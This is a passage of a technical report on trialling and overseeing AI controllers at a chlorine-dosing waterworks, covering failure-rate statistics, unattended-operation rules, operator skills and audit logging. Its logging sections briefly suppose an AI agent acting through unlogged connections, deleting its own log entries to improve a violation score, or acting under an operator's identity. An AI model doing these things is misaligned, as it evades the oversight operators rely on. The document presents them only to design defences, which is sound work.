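Desalination is at an earlier stage. Novo's survey of reinforcement learning for desalination and related membrane processes, *When the plant learns to run itself*, notes that every result it cites came from a simulation. The review *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* also finds that many studies of learned membrane control tested it only on models. Many commercial tools only make recommendations. One supplier's recommendations saved up to 5% of energy at a large plant in the Middle East, measured under a recognised protocol. Mohtada Sadrzadeh, a researcher in the field, told Novo that he expects early use in a supporting role within three to five years and fully autonomous control in perhaps five to ten.

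*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes the Cognizant laboratory's chlorine controllers, which aim to keep chlorine between 0.2 and 0.4 mg/L at 17 monitored points in a simulated distribution network. Ledesma's controller ran only on the laboratory network.

More trials are planned for wastewater. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes a 31-month project in which AI will only advise operators, in real time, at two US plants. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* describes a full-scale test of machine-learning control of disinfection with chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia. That trial should be more relevant to the example works than any saving on coagulant.

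### What six months without a failure proves

Suppose the AI controller runs for six months, the length of demonstration that some regulators require before unattended operation, and never gives an unsafe command. If such failures happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no failures = e^(−rate × years)

At a rate of 6 a year, the chance of a clean six months is e^(−3), or 5%. At 95% confidence, the trial therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 6 a year. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three:

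highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ years without a failure

To show a failure rate below 0.01 a year, the works would need to run for 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 years without a failure. A controller that gives two unsafe commands a year, as assumed in the example, has a 37% chance of passing the six-month trial.

Counting decisions instead of months doesn't lower the limit on failures. A controller that chooses a setpoint every 20 minutes makes about 13,000 decisions in six months and 26,000 in a year. If none of the first 13,000 fails, the rule gives a failure rate below 3 in 13,000 per decision, which still allows up to about 6 failures a year.

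A trial gives weaker evidence if failures happen mainly in storms. A controller that fails in 63% of storms has a 5% chance of completing a trial with three storms without failing. Running the same controller at 300 works for a year would give 300 years of experience. But the works would have to be similar for their results to be combined, and a regional flood could trigger the same error at dozens of them in the same week.

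The trial can be much shorter if the protective layers are independent. If each of the two layers at the works has its own analyser, about 1 unsafe command in 285 gets past both, using the failure rates assumed earlier. The AI controller can then give up to 2.8 unsafe commands a year without causing more than 0.01 harmful events a year. Showing that it stays within that limit takes 3 ÷ 2.8 years, or about 13 months, without an unsafe command. If the layers share an analyser, about 1 unsafe command in 48 gets past both, and the trial would have to last more than six years.

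This works only if the operator counts every unsafe command, including the ones that a protection stopped. The figures for the protections need their own evidence. For a shut-off relay, 300 successful tests in a row would support a failure probability below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. One works running four tests a year would need 75 years to complete them, so in practice the evidence has to come from many relays of the same type.

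### Testing with faults, storms and algae

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose, so that testers don't have to wait years for them to occur. With the real PLC connected to a simulated plant, a tester can raise the analyser reading by 0.5 mg/L, hold the flow reading at 100 cubic metres an hour while the simulated flow drops to 10, or switch the dosing pump to manual. Each test needs a pass condition written beforehand. For instance, when the pump is in manual, the AI controller should stop sending commands and the PLC should call an operator.

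Staff can repeat some of these tests on the live works. They can unplug the AI computer and check that the PLC takes over within two minutes. They can also turn the AI off, close the valve on one sample pipe and see how many analysers stop responding. If two stop, the protections are less independent than they appear in the drawings.

Storm tests should vary the speed, size and timing of the change in the water. The example works might start with water that uses up an extra 0.02 mg/L of chlorine each minute, double that rate, then repeat both tests with one analyser offline. *Intelligent Control of Wastewater Treatment using Model Predictive Control & Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, tested a controller in dry weather, rain and storms on a digital twin. If a controller passes 60 different simulated storms, the rule of three puts its failure rate in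 storms of that kind below about 5%, though real storms may differ from the simulated ones.

Another test is an unusual algal bloom, which Novo lists among the conditions that can fall outside a model's training data. Algae can raise the pH of river water on sunny days, and chlorine disinfects less well at high pH. Suppose this raises the Ct that the works needs from 15 to 24 mg·min/L. With 25 minutes of contact time, the minimum residual rises from 0.6 to 0.96 mg/L. A setpoint of 0.8 mg/L is then unsafe, even though the operating envelope permits it and every chlorine reading looks normal. The envelope therefore needs a pH limit, which replaying an ordinary year or operating for six quiet months would not have revealed.

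Fault injection is most useful for checking that the protections respond as designed. It does not give a failure rate for the plant, because the tester chooses the faults and how often to cause them. It also covers only faults that someone thought of.

### When to go back a stage

The rule of three assumes that the controller and the plant stay the same throughout the trial. After a significant change, earlier months without a failure are much weaker evidence of a low failure rate, and the operator has to repeat some of the tests.

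| Change | Go back to | What the tests should check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Replay and simulator, then shadow mode | New weights may change the response to any condition |
| New analyser | Hardware in the loop, then shadow mode | Range, units and delay may differ |
| PLC or SCADA update | Hardware in the loop | Limits and handover may no longer work |
| Faster intake pump, new water source or new chemical | Simulator, after updating it | Delays, chlorine use and safe limits may have changed |
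| Wider setpoint range | Simulator, then shadow mode for the new range | Earlier trials did not cover these commands |

Lademann and colleagues note that new equipment or gradual wear may require engineers to adapt the simulator and retrain the controller, usually with a new search for suitable training settings. This can be expensive, so a water utility should budget for repeat tests when it buys the controller.

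Gradual changes are harder to spot because nobody announces them. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* lists microbes growing on surfaces, maintenance and the seasons as causes of drift, and says a model in long-term use will probably need periodic retraining or small continuous updates. Coblin and colleagues set up tests on data from one week, one month and three months after training to see how change affected their models' performance. The example works could run the same tests on its own data to decide how often to check its model, since a yearly check would be too rare if errors doubled after a month.

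A controller that keeps learning in service is much harder to retest. RLTune starts from a year or two of plant data and then continues to adapt, according to WaterWorld. Six months without a failure would then be the combined record of many slightly different controllers, and the latest might have run for only a day. The operator could freeze the controller in service and let a copy learn in shadow mode, then replace the frozen version with the copy every few months, after the copy passes the tests. If the supplier cannot separate learning from control, the operator should keep the bounds so narrow that no setpoint inside them could harm anyone.

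## Running a plant with no operator on site

Waterworks were running without staff on site well before anyone proposed learned controllers for them. TPO's *Advanced Instruments, an Expert Staff* (2023), a trade-magazine profile, describes a Massachusetts plant whose staff proved at startup that it could run fully automated overnight. They call it the only plant of its grade in the state without round-the-clock staffing. They also had engineers add a backup in case the meter for the combined flow from the filters fails. An operator can flip a switch so that the plant doses its chemicals from the total of the four individual filter meters. When no one is on site overnight, using this backup requires an alarm for the failed meter and a person to respond to it.

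### What the rules require

Ten US states and Ontario write shared design standards for waterworks through the Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board. The board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012) includes a policy, first adopted in 1997, on running surface-water plants unattended. The current edition dates from 2022, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards*, so an applicant should check the 2012 conditions in the table below against the 2022 edition.

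The board's documents are guidance, which each state adapts to its own law, but states can make parts of them binding. Wyoming, though not a member, wrote specific sections of the 2018 edition into its rules, according to the Wyoming Environmental Quality Council's *Statement of Principal Reasons for Adoption*. Wisconsin, a member, has its own binding rule, NR 810.21 of the Wisconsin Administrative Code, *Unattended water treatment plant operation*. Most of the rule's conditions apply to plants that treat for acute contaminants, which can make people ill quickly.

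| Subject | Great Lakes board's policy (2012) | Wisconsin's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | Major and minor alarms on all critical functions | Alarms on critical features, including eight listed problems such as a chemical feed outside its desired range |
| Shutdown | Automatic on every major alarm, with no automatic restart afterwards | No condition |
| Standby | A certified operator with remote control, within a reasonable response time | Designated standby operators; the manual names primary and secondary responders |
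| Site visits | By a certified operator, at least once a day | By an operator, daily |
| Checks of control and communications | At least weekly | Covered in the plant's manual, with no set interval |
| Stored water | Enough for demand and disinfection contact time during a shutdown | Enough, by engineering analysis, to allow time to respond and solve the problem |
| Demonstration | Six months or more, with a certified operator on duty | Six months for surface water; the supplier then sends the state a list of the alarms |
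| Manual control | Of all equipment and functions | Of all equipment and functions |

Several of these conditions would have helped in the overdoses described earlier. At Spencer an alarm sounded in an empty plant, and a standby operator with a working alarm link would have heard it. At Sandy a snowstorm stopped the daily visit, and neither set of rules covers what to do when nobody can get there. Even with on-time visits every 24 hours, a fault that triggers no alarm lasts 12 hours on average, and in that time the example works sends out 1,200 cubic metres of water.

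Australia's guidelines recommend round-the-clock monitoring of chlorination alarms. The Netherlands sets a maximum failure rate for the Maeslant barrier, a pair of gates that protects Rotterdam from storm surges. The barrier may fail to close at most once in 100 requests. The North American rules set no such limit, so a plant could meet every condition in the table with a shut-off relay that fails one time in ten. A numerical limit avoids that problem, but it is only as good as the analysis used to show that the plant meets it.

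### What the rules leave out about learned controllers

Both sets of rules describe automation in general terms, and neither mentions controllers that learned their behaviour from data. A plant with an AI controller could meet every condition and still have serious gaps.

Wisconsin requires an alarm when chemical feed goes outside the "desired range", but the rule does not specify who sets the range. Suppose the software raises the alarm when the chlorine residual is more than 0.2 mg/L from the current setpoint, and the AI controller chooses the setpoint. If the controller chooses 0.5 mg/L, the loop will hold the residual at that level, below the critical limit of 0.6 mg/L, and no alarm will sound. The alarm limits therefore have to be fixed values in a device that the AI controller cannot write to.

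Another gap is that the control system can hide a fault if it responds to minor alarms by itself, as the board wants. Automatic adjustment is sensible for a brief change in flow. But if the dosing pump is wearing out, the controller may speed it up a little every day and keep the residual at 1 mg/L, until the pump can go no faster and the residual suddenly drops. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the same warning about conventional automation, which can "camouflage" a failure until it is beyond control. The works therefore needs an alarm on the pump's speed as well as one on the residual.

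The ban on automatic restart after a major alarm covers the plant but not the AI controller. Suppose the AI controller gives a bad setpoint, the plant shuts down, and an operator restarts it on the PLC's ordinary loop. The policy would still let the software hand control back to the AI an hour later. An operator should have to approve that handover too, after finding out what went wrong.

Six months without trouble would also be consistent with several unsafe commands a year, as the earlier calculation showed. The rules do not require a new demonstration after someone retrains the model. The alarm list Wisconsin asks for would omit any bad setpoint that the PLC blocked without raising an alarm. A state reviewer could also ask for a count of blocked setpoints, at almost no cost to the plant.

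The board also wants a manual with step-by-step procedures for understanding and using the control system "under all water quality conditions". Nobody can write such procedures for a neural network, but a manual can describe the operating envelope, the fallback controller and how to switch the AI off, which is probably what an operator needs at night. The Utah Administrative Code warns that a plant's own operator may be unable to maintain highly sophisticated automation. The warning predates these AI products but applies well to them. The code also requires the plant to have adequate funding for maintenance.

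The weekly checks are easier to adapt. Staff could feed the AI controller the same 50 recorded situations every week and compare its setpoints with the saved ones. If a frozen model's setpoints change, either the model is no longer the version they tested or something between the sensors and the model has changed.

### How long there is to respond

The board's phrase "reasonable response time" has to become a number for each plant. At the example works, a night call-out after an automatic shutdown might go like this:

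| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The alarm reaches the operator, who wakes up and reads it | 20 minutes |
| Drive of 40 kilometres | 50 minutes |
| Diagnosis | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Repair, restart and tests of the water | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Total | 4 hours 10 minutes |

The town meanwhile lives on stored water:

time until the tank is empty = stored water ÷ demand

A tank holding 800 cubic metres can meet a demand of 100 cubic metres an hour for 8 hours, or for 6 hours without using the fire reserve. Either is more than enough time to restart the works. If a large fire raises demand to 300 cubic metres an hour, the tank lasts 2 hours 40 minutes, and the town runs out of water an hour and a half before the works restarts.

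The town has enough water to fight a short fire during the outage. Ordinary demand over that time takes 417 cubic metres and leaves 383. Firefighting uses an extra 200 an hour, so the remaining water would last about 1 hour 55 minutes. Covering a fire that lasts the whole outage would require a tank of 1,250 cubic metres or a response from the works that is 90 minutes faster. A standby operator who lived ten minutes away would save 40 minutes. The other 50 would have to come from faster diagnosis and repair, for example by keeping a spare dosing pump connected.

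Restarting the plant from home would save the operator a drive to the site. The board bans automated startup after a major alarm but does not expressly ban an operator from restarting the plant remotely, so the works should settle with its state reviewer whether this is allowed. There is reason for caution, because clearing an alarm at Sandy set off the fluoride pump.

These figures assume a full tank. A tank that is half full after the evening peak lasts four hours at ordinary demand, which is ten minutes less than needed even without a fire. So the works needs to keep at least 417 cubic metres in the tank at all times, which also limits how far a pump-energy optimiser may draw it down.

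Refilling the tank takes much longer than emptying it. If the works can produce at most 120 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 100, only 20 an hour are left for refilling, so replacing 417 cubic metres takes about 21 hours. A second shutdown before then starts with less water. In *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, van den Brink and de Goederen examine a similar problem in Rotterdam, where one storm might damage the barrier and another arrive before it is repaired. Storms often come in series, so a waterworks should check whether its stored water would last through two shutdowns in a day.

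Stored water helps only if the works stops before bad water reaches the tank. Suppose the shut-off fails and the works sends out underdosed water for three hours. As much as 300 cubic metres of it could be in the tank, mixed with the good water, and the operator can no longer rely on any of the tank's 800 cubic metres. Two tanks of 400 cubic metres, filled in turn, would limit the damage. If staff can close off the contaminated one, the other supplies the town for four hours.

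When the analyser detects underdosed water, that water is 20 minutes from the first house. An operator who needs 70 minutes to wake up and drive to the works cannot stop it in time, so the shut-off has to be automatic. There is far more time to restart a stopped plant.

### Whether to rely on people

Engineers and psychologists have long disagreed about what to leave to the operator of an automated plant. Bainbridge argues that automation takes away the easy parts of the job and leaves people to watch the system and take over when it fails, two tasks they do badly, largely because of the automation.

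Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making people write down the readings does not solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. In the studies Bainbridge describes, experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has spent five years watching an automated plant may now control it like an inexperienced one. At the chlorine works, that person might raise the dose, see no change after five minutes and raise it again, causing the same hunting as the badly tuned controller.

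Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called out at 3 a.m. doesn't have that time and starts with only a single alarm message.

Unattended operation removes part of the difficulty of continuous monitoring, because the plant relies on alarms instead of an operator watching a screen all night. But someone still has to notice when the alarms stop working, and operators who visit only once a day find it harder to maintain their skills and their feel for the plant.

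A learned controller also makes decisions harder to check. Bainbridge argues that operators can monitor a computer's decisions in detail only if it uses methods, and works at a speed, that they can follow. Operators can't follow a neural network's reasoning in this way. If it chooses 0.9 mg/L, an operator can see that the value looks reasonable, but 1.1 mg/L would look just as reasonable, and in a storm only one of them may be right.

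Bainbridge's paper argues from earlier studies, with examples from process plants and aircraft. It does not measure how often operators of automated waterworks fail to respond, and it could not have covered learned controllers.

### The Maeslant barrier

The Dutch designers of the Maeslant barrier let a computer decide when to close it because they distrusted operators more than software. Human error had played a large part in accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a TU Delft master's thesis (Waasdorp, 2025), describes how the barrier works. About two million people live behind it. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres long, rest in docks on either side of the waterway between Rotterdam and the sea. The computer combines weather forecasts, water levels and the state of the equipment. When it predicts a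 water level at Rotterdam of about 3 metres above the Dutch reference level, it starts the closure itself. Motors swing the gates out, and the gates fill with water and sink to the riverbed.

Automating the decision to close the barrier makes sense because an operator would get little practice at it. Van den Brink and de Goederen put the expected frequency of closure at once in ten years, so an operator might face the decision three or four times in a career. Closing the barrier unnecessarily blocks one of the world's busiest ports, and closing it too late could flood a city.

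According to *Failure Analysis of the Hydraulic Drive System in a Storm Surge Barrier* (2001), the whole barrier was allowed to fail one time in 1,000, and its hydraulic drive and control system less than one time in a million. Dutch officials measure the risk of failure as the chance that the barrier does not close when requested, the definition used in *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), a government evaluation of flood defences. The probability of failure on demand for the relay at the chlorine works is the same kind of figure.

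The law now allows one failure in 100 requests, ten times the rate in the design target, and Waasdorp reports serious doubts about the analysis behind this limit. Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier, uses a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts could combine to prevent closure. In 2022 the agency's own statutory assessment found that outsiders could not verify the analysis because its assumptions and data were unclear.

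Waasdorp found that the fault tree gives a 0.7 chance that the barrier does not close. The software that steers the dock doors contributes most, and placing it one reliability class higher lowers the total to 0.56. The figure may well be too pessimistic, because the software estimates come from an outdated method that researchers have criticised as unreliable.

It also appears to leave out the staff. Analysts add human rescue procedures afterwards, to cover cases where the automatic systems fail. If 0.7 really is the figure without people, the legal standard implies:

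0.7 × chance that people fail to rescue the closure = 0.01

The staff could then fail at most about one time in 70. Waasdorp lists the unverified reliability of these human actions as one of the three main gaps in the analysis. Because of these gaps, the real chance of failure could be anywhere from half to ten times the official estimate.

The barrier's record is too short to settle the question. It has been in service since 1997, so at one closure every ten years, it would have had to close for about three storms by now. As with the shut-off relay, showing a failure rate below one in 100 would require about 300 successful closures in a row, or 3,000 years of storms at that rate. Waasdorp notes that performance data from full storm conditions are scarce, so analysts rely on expert judgement and general failure databases.

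A system built to avoid depending on people therefore seems to depend on them heavily. Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008), in *Human factors in system reliability*, drew a similar conclusion from the barrier's history. They write that people cannot be excluded from its operation or decision-making, and that there is no definitive solution for its reliability, which comes from continuous improvement. Bainbridge had already pointed out that designers who remove the operator remain a source of human error.

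The accident statistics behind the original decision are also biased, because investigators write a report when an operator causes a disaster but much less often when one prevents it. Sandy is unusual because the record includes both the workers who caused the overdose and the passing employee who ended it.

Neither side's evidence comes from a learned controller, but the response times at the example works suggest how to divide the job between automation and people. Underdosed water has to be stopped within 20 minutes, which no one at home can do reliably, so the Maeslant barrier designers' case for automation holds for that task. Restarting the works takes hours and requires someone to understand why it stopped. An automatic restart could repeat the fault, so a person should decide when to restart, and needs enough practice to do it well.

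### Keeping operators able to take over

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. At the example works, an operator could do this during one daily visit each week, switching off both the AI controller and the PLC's trim and holding the residual at 1 mg/L by hand for an hour. With the ten-minute delay, an hour allows about six corrections, enough to relearn how slowly the water responds. The pump cap and the separate shut-off stay on throughout.

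The risk in this drill is that the pump will be left in manual, which is how the accidents at Spencer and Sandy both began. The PLC should time the drill and call a second person if the pump is not back in automatic after 90 minutes.

Operators cannot practise for a flood on the town's water system, so they have to practise for it on a simulator. Bainbridge considers a primitive simulator adequate for learning how a process basically behaves, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she recommends training people in general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures cannot cover everything, and an operator who has only learned to follow them will struggle in a situation they don't cover.

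The works should also test its response-time budget. An unannounced call-out at 2 a.m. twice a year would show whether the operator arrives within 70 minutes. If the whole exercise takes five hours, the minimum tank level has to rise from 417 to 500 cubic metres.

Faking AI controller failures during normal operation to keep operators alert is a worse idea. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system that seems to fail often. Planting bad advice during a trial, as suggested earlier, is different if the operators know the trial includes such tests.

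The works needs to limit how often its alarms call someone out. If it has two false night alarms a week and one real emergency a year, only one call in 105 is real, and even a conscientious operator will begin to assume that the next one is false. The works could allow one false night call a month and require staff to find and fix the cause whenever there are more, for example by cleaning a sample pipe or replacing an analyser. Widening the critical limits of 0.6 and 4 mg/L would also reduce the number of calls, but would defeat the purpose of the alarm.

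False alarms also reduce the stored water, because the board's policy is to shut the plant down at every major alarm. If each false shutdown lasts two hours, the tank loses 200 cubic metres and takes another ten hours to refill, so two false shutdowns a week leave it below full for 24 hours. Requiring a low reading to last two minutes before it counts would prevent many false shutdowns, but would leave only 18 of the 20 minutes available to stop bad water.

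The plant can send a short signal every five minutes to an off-site monitoring service, which phones the operator if the signals stop. This would reveal a failure in the alarm system itself, such as a dead radio link or an unplugged dialler, long before the weekly check.

The operator who answers an alarm also needs more than the alarm message. A one-page summary of the last 24 hours could show the flow, the residual, the pump rate, every AI setpoint and every change someone made on site. It would replace some of the half-hour that the operators Bainbridge described spent getting a feel for the plant, and help the operator diagnose the problem faster.

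Finally, more than one person has to know how to run the plant. Rijkswaterstaat reports in a procurement document that it tried several kinds of contract to get a new system for the Maeslant barrier and that all of them failed, partly because the necessary expertise is so scarce. A small town with one experienced operator faces a similar shortage whenever that operator goes on holiday. If nobody else can dose chlorine by hand, the plant should not run unattended while the operator is away.

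## Recording every action and finding the ones not recorded

An operator called out at night can reconstruct what happened only from the plant's records. The AI controller at the example works makes about 26,000 setpoint decisions a year, and nobody will watch or remember them all. For any one of them, an investigator may have to check whether the controller was authorised to make it and whether it was logged.

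Whether an action was authorised and whether it was recorded are separate questions. An unauthorised action is one outside the authority the operator granted the controller. An unrecorded action is one that affected the physical process but does not appear in the control log.

| | Recorded | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The AI controller raises the setpoint from 1.0 to 1.1 mg/L before a storm, and the log has the entry | An operator doses by hand for an hour as practice and writes nothing down |
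| Unauthorised | A retrained model that nobody has tested chooses 0.9 mg/L, and the log gives its version number | A language-model agent changes the pump speed through a maintenance connection that has no log |

A complete log can therefore contain many unauthorised actions. The 0.9 mg/L in the table is an ordinary value, and only the version number shows that the action was unauthorised. Gaps in the log often have a harmless explanation, such as the operator's practice hour, but staff who find a harmless gap every week will stop investigating gaps.

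### Three months of faults at Maroochy

The best-known case of unauthorised and unrecorded commands in a water system involved a person, not an AI. Maroochy Shire, north of Brisbane in Australia, controlled 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. In early 2000, pumps stopped when they should have been running or ran continuously, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it.

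Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* reconstructs the events largely from the court case. Vitek Boden had worked for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, and supervised the installation of the control system. He resigned in December 1999, and the council turned him down for a job the following month. He then drove around the area with a laptop, a two-way radio and one of the contractor's pumping-station computers, and sent commands that altered the stations' settings and disabled alarms.

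Staff mistook the results for faults because the system was new and recorded very little. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), engineers could see simple messages such as "pump running" or "tank full" but had no log of commands. The utility's operations coordinator recalled in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that staff first suspected a neighbouring control system or badly implemented software. The contractor reinstalled all the software, but the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have caused by itself.

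Mr Yager, an investigator from the contractor, began recording all the radio traffic. The corrupting messages appeared to come from pumping station 14, but he went there and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then renumbered the real station 14 as station 3, so that any later message from "station 14" had to be false.

On 16 March he blocked the false station for a while, but the intruder briefly shut him out of the network and came back as station 1. By then the investigators knew someone was sending the commands, but they could not stop the intruder. The council sent workers out to run pumps by hand, but one station still overflowed on 26 March. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain and creek into a tidal canal, killing marine life. Idaho National Laboratory puts the cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000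 for the contractor. The number of faults did not return to normal until October.

Police stopped Boden's car on 23 April, about an hour after someone using the identity of station 4 had disabled the alarms at four stations. The station computer in the car had its address set to 4. The laptop's start-up and shutdown times also matched the attack times in Yager's log, which was strong evidence because the two records were independent.

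The trial also showed how easily repair work can be confused with an attack. Boden's defence pointed to identical messages sent on the same day from addresses 0, 99 and 4, and argued that a malfunction or a council employee could have caused the messages in the charges. Engineers testified that the messages from addresses 0 and 99 came from staff using the same configuration program to try to undo the damage. If each person had used a separate identity, the log would have shown who sent each message. The jury convicted Boden on 30 counts, and he was sentenced to two years in prison. According to the summary on Queensland Judgments, the appeal court set aside six of the convictions in May 2002 but left the sentence in place.

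The missing records also put the utility at legal risk. According to Computerwoche, the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute the utility until it disclosed that it suspected a hacker. The utility's engineer at the time has since recommended that SCADA systems record every device access and every command, especially those to or from remote sites.

Maroochy is one case, and it is well known partly because a court published the details. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no comprehensive public compilation of such incidents existed. Boden disguised himself, but an AI controller can cause the same confusion without doing so. If the plant keeps no record of commands, a bad command from a neural network will also look like a sticking valve.

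### What each entry should contain

A useful log entry traces one decision from the model's input readings to what the equipment did. Suppose the AI controller at the example works requests a chlorine setpoint of 1.3 mg/L, above its permitted maximum of 1.2 mg/L.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:20:00, from the plant's shared clock | What came first |
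| Inputs | Flow 100 m³/h; analysers 0.99 and 1.01 mg/L; chlorine use 0.6 mg/L | Whether the model had correct information |
| Model version | Version 12, with a fingerprint of the file | Whether anyone had tested this model |
| Proposed command | Setpoint of 1.3 mg/L | What the AI tried to do |
| Command after limits | 1.0 mg/L, the last valid setpoint | Whether the PLC's limits worked |
| Command sent | Pump rate of 1.33 L/h | What the pump should have done |
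| Equipment response | Pump in automatic, running at 1.33 L/h; residual 1.0 mg/L at 14:30 | What the pump did, and its effect |
| Authority | Operating envelope, version 4, with the approving manager's name | Whether the AI could act in these conditions |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

Many systems record only one of the three commands. If a system records only the proposed value, an investigator would think the works ran at 1.3 mg/L that afternoon. If it records only the command sent, nobody would learn that the AI controller keeps proposing forbidden setpoints, and the count of unsafe commands, which the length of a trial depends on, would be too low. Recording the equipment response is just as important, as the pump left in manual at Sandy showed.

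The log should record the input values the model received, which may differ from what the analyser measured. If a software update swaps two signals, the historian will hold correct readings while the model works from wrong ones. Saved inputs also let staff check the log. A frozen neural network normally gives the same answer to the same inputs, so if staff rerun version 12 on the saved inputs and get 1.1 instead of the logged 1.3, the log, the model or the version number is wrong.

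That check is less reliable for a language-model agent, because its output is usually partly random. The log should therefore also contain the full text the agent received, the text it produced and every tool it called. Any explanation the agent gives for its decision is worth saving, but it is also generated text and may not describe what led to the command.

All the clocks have to agree. Suppose the AI computer's clock runs 12 minutes fast. It sends a command at 14:20 and logs it at 14:32. The residual rises at 14:30, after the usual ten-minute delay, so the records show the rise first and the AI appears to be responding to a change it caused. Setting every clock from one server prevents this. Each entry also needs a serial number, so that a jump from 5,017 to 5,019 reveals a lost or deleted entry.

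The works also needs a rule for when the log fails, for example because the disk is full. Abrams and Weiss list log storage capacity and the response to logging failures among the controls in a NIST security catalogue. At the example works, the simplest response is for the PLC's ordinary loop to take over from the AI controller until logging works again.

### Who gave the command

Suppose the setpoint dropped to 0.8 mg/L at 2:10 a.m. and the log lists the user as "operator". If three operators, the supplier's support desk and the AI controller all use that login, there are five possible sources. The people may not remember whether they made the change, and the investigator may not trust the AI controller's own log.

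CISA recommends a separate identity for the AI, which means giving the AI controller its own account that can write only the chlorine setpoint. Each person also needs a separate login. The AI must not be able to read the operators' stored passwords, or an agent could still act under a person's name. The PLC also has to check the sender's identity. At Maroochy, that identity was a station number that anyone with the configuration program could change.

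When an agent acts on someone's instructions, the log should name both of them. If an operator types "bring the chlorine up a bit" and the agent writes 1.2 mg/L, the log should show that the operator made the request and the agent chose the number. Otherwise, it could appear that the operator chose 1.2 or that the agent acted on its own.

Nobody has finished a standard for this yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from NIST, proposes a project on the subject. In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, and Galluzzo is scheduled to give a talk on the next steps,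 *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), on 10 November 2026. The draft covers business computer systems in general, so a utility will probably have to work out for itself how to apply the result to a PLC.

The AI controller must also be unable to change or delete its own log entries. This precaution matters even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. An agent told to free disk space could delete last winter's records, and a controller scored on the number of logged violations would score better if some were deleted. An intruder who took over the AI's account would also have the AI's access to the log.

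The works can send each entry to a separate computer that lets the AI add entries but not change them. Each entry can also include a fingerprint of the one before, so that altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the fingerprint in the next. Someone with full control of the log computer could still recalculate all the later fingerprints. Sending the latest fingerprint every hour to the off-site monitoring service, which already receives the plant's five-minute signal, would expose this. Fingerprints cannot reveal an action that was never logged, so the PLC should also keep its own record of every setpoint it receives.

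### What a historian leaves out

Many plants rely on the historian, a database of process data, as their record of what happened. Historians save space by storing averages, or by storing a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount. Either method works for studying last winter's storms but can erase a short action.

Suppose the dosing pump normally runs at 1.25 litres an hour, and something drives it to its cap of 3.3 for four minutes. The dose rises to nearly 4 mg/L and the residual to about 3.5. This is too low for the automatic shutdown and too brief for the five-minute rule that hands control to the fallback. The pump's average for that hour is:

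(56 × 1.25 + 4 × 3.3) ÷ 60 = 1.39 litres an hour

The works would use the same amount in an hour when the flow was 111 cubic metres instead of 100, so the averages would not raise suspicion. Storing only large changes has a similar weakness. If the historian saves the residual only after a change of more than 0.3 mg/L, a fall from 1.0 to 0.75 is not recorded. Even a historian that keeps every reading it gets can miss a 40-second burst if SCADA polls the site once a minute.

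Commands and mode changes are events, so the plant should record each one as it happens instead of sampling at intervals. The plant can keep measurements at full detail for as long as an investigation might need them, which is usually longer than the legal minimum for logs. This needs little storage, since fifty signals saved every second at 16 bytes each take up about 25 gigabytes a year.

### Comparing independent records

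An action that bypasses the log leaves no entry in it, but usually leaves evidence elsewhere. Staff can find the action by comparing the log with that evidence, as a bookkeeper finds a missing payment by comparing the cash book with the bank statement. The Queensland Audit Office's *Security of critical water infrastructure* observes that organisations commonly secure their financial systems, but not always the computers that control infrastructure. They may also be more likely to check their financial records against other evidence than their control logs.

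| Independent record | What to compare | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Every write command reaching the PLC, against the log | Commands from an unknown computer, or from the AI but not logged | Changes that someone makes at the pump's own panel |
| Pump run-time | An hours counter on the motor, against logged running time | A pump running when the log has it off | A change of speed |
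| Energy use | The electricity meter, against logged pumping | Two unlogged hours of a 15 kW supply pump, or 30 kWh | The small dosing pump, whose use disappears among the lights and heaters |
| PLC program | The running program, against the approved copy | A deleted pump cap or a changed alarm limit | A change that someone reversed before the comparison |
| Chemical stock | The fall in the tank, against logged use | Solution that left the tank by any route | When it left, and where it went |

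Network traffic gives the most exact comparison. If the AI controller repeats its current setpoint every minute, the log and a separate network recorder should each hold 1,440 setpoint commands a day. Any extra command on the recorder needs an explanation. CISA recommends collecting network-flow and access logs for AI systems, which would provide some of this data. A flow log shows only which computers communicated, so the recorder also has to capture the commands themselves.

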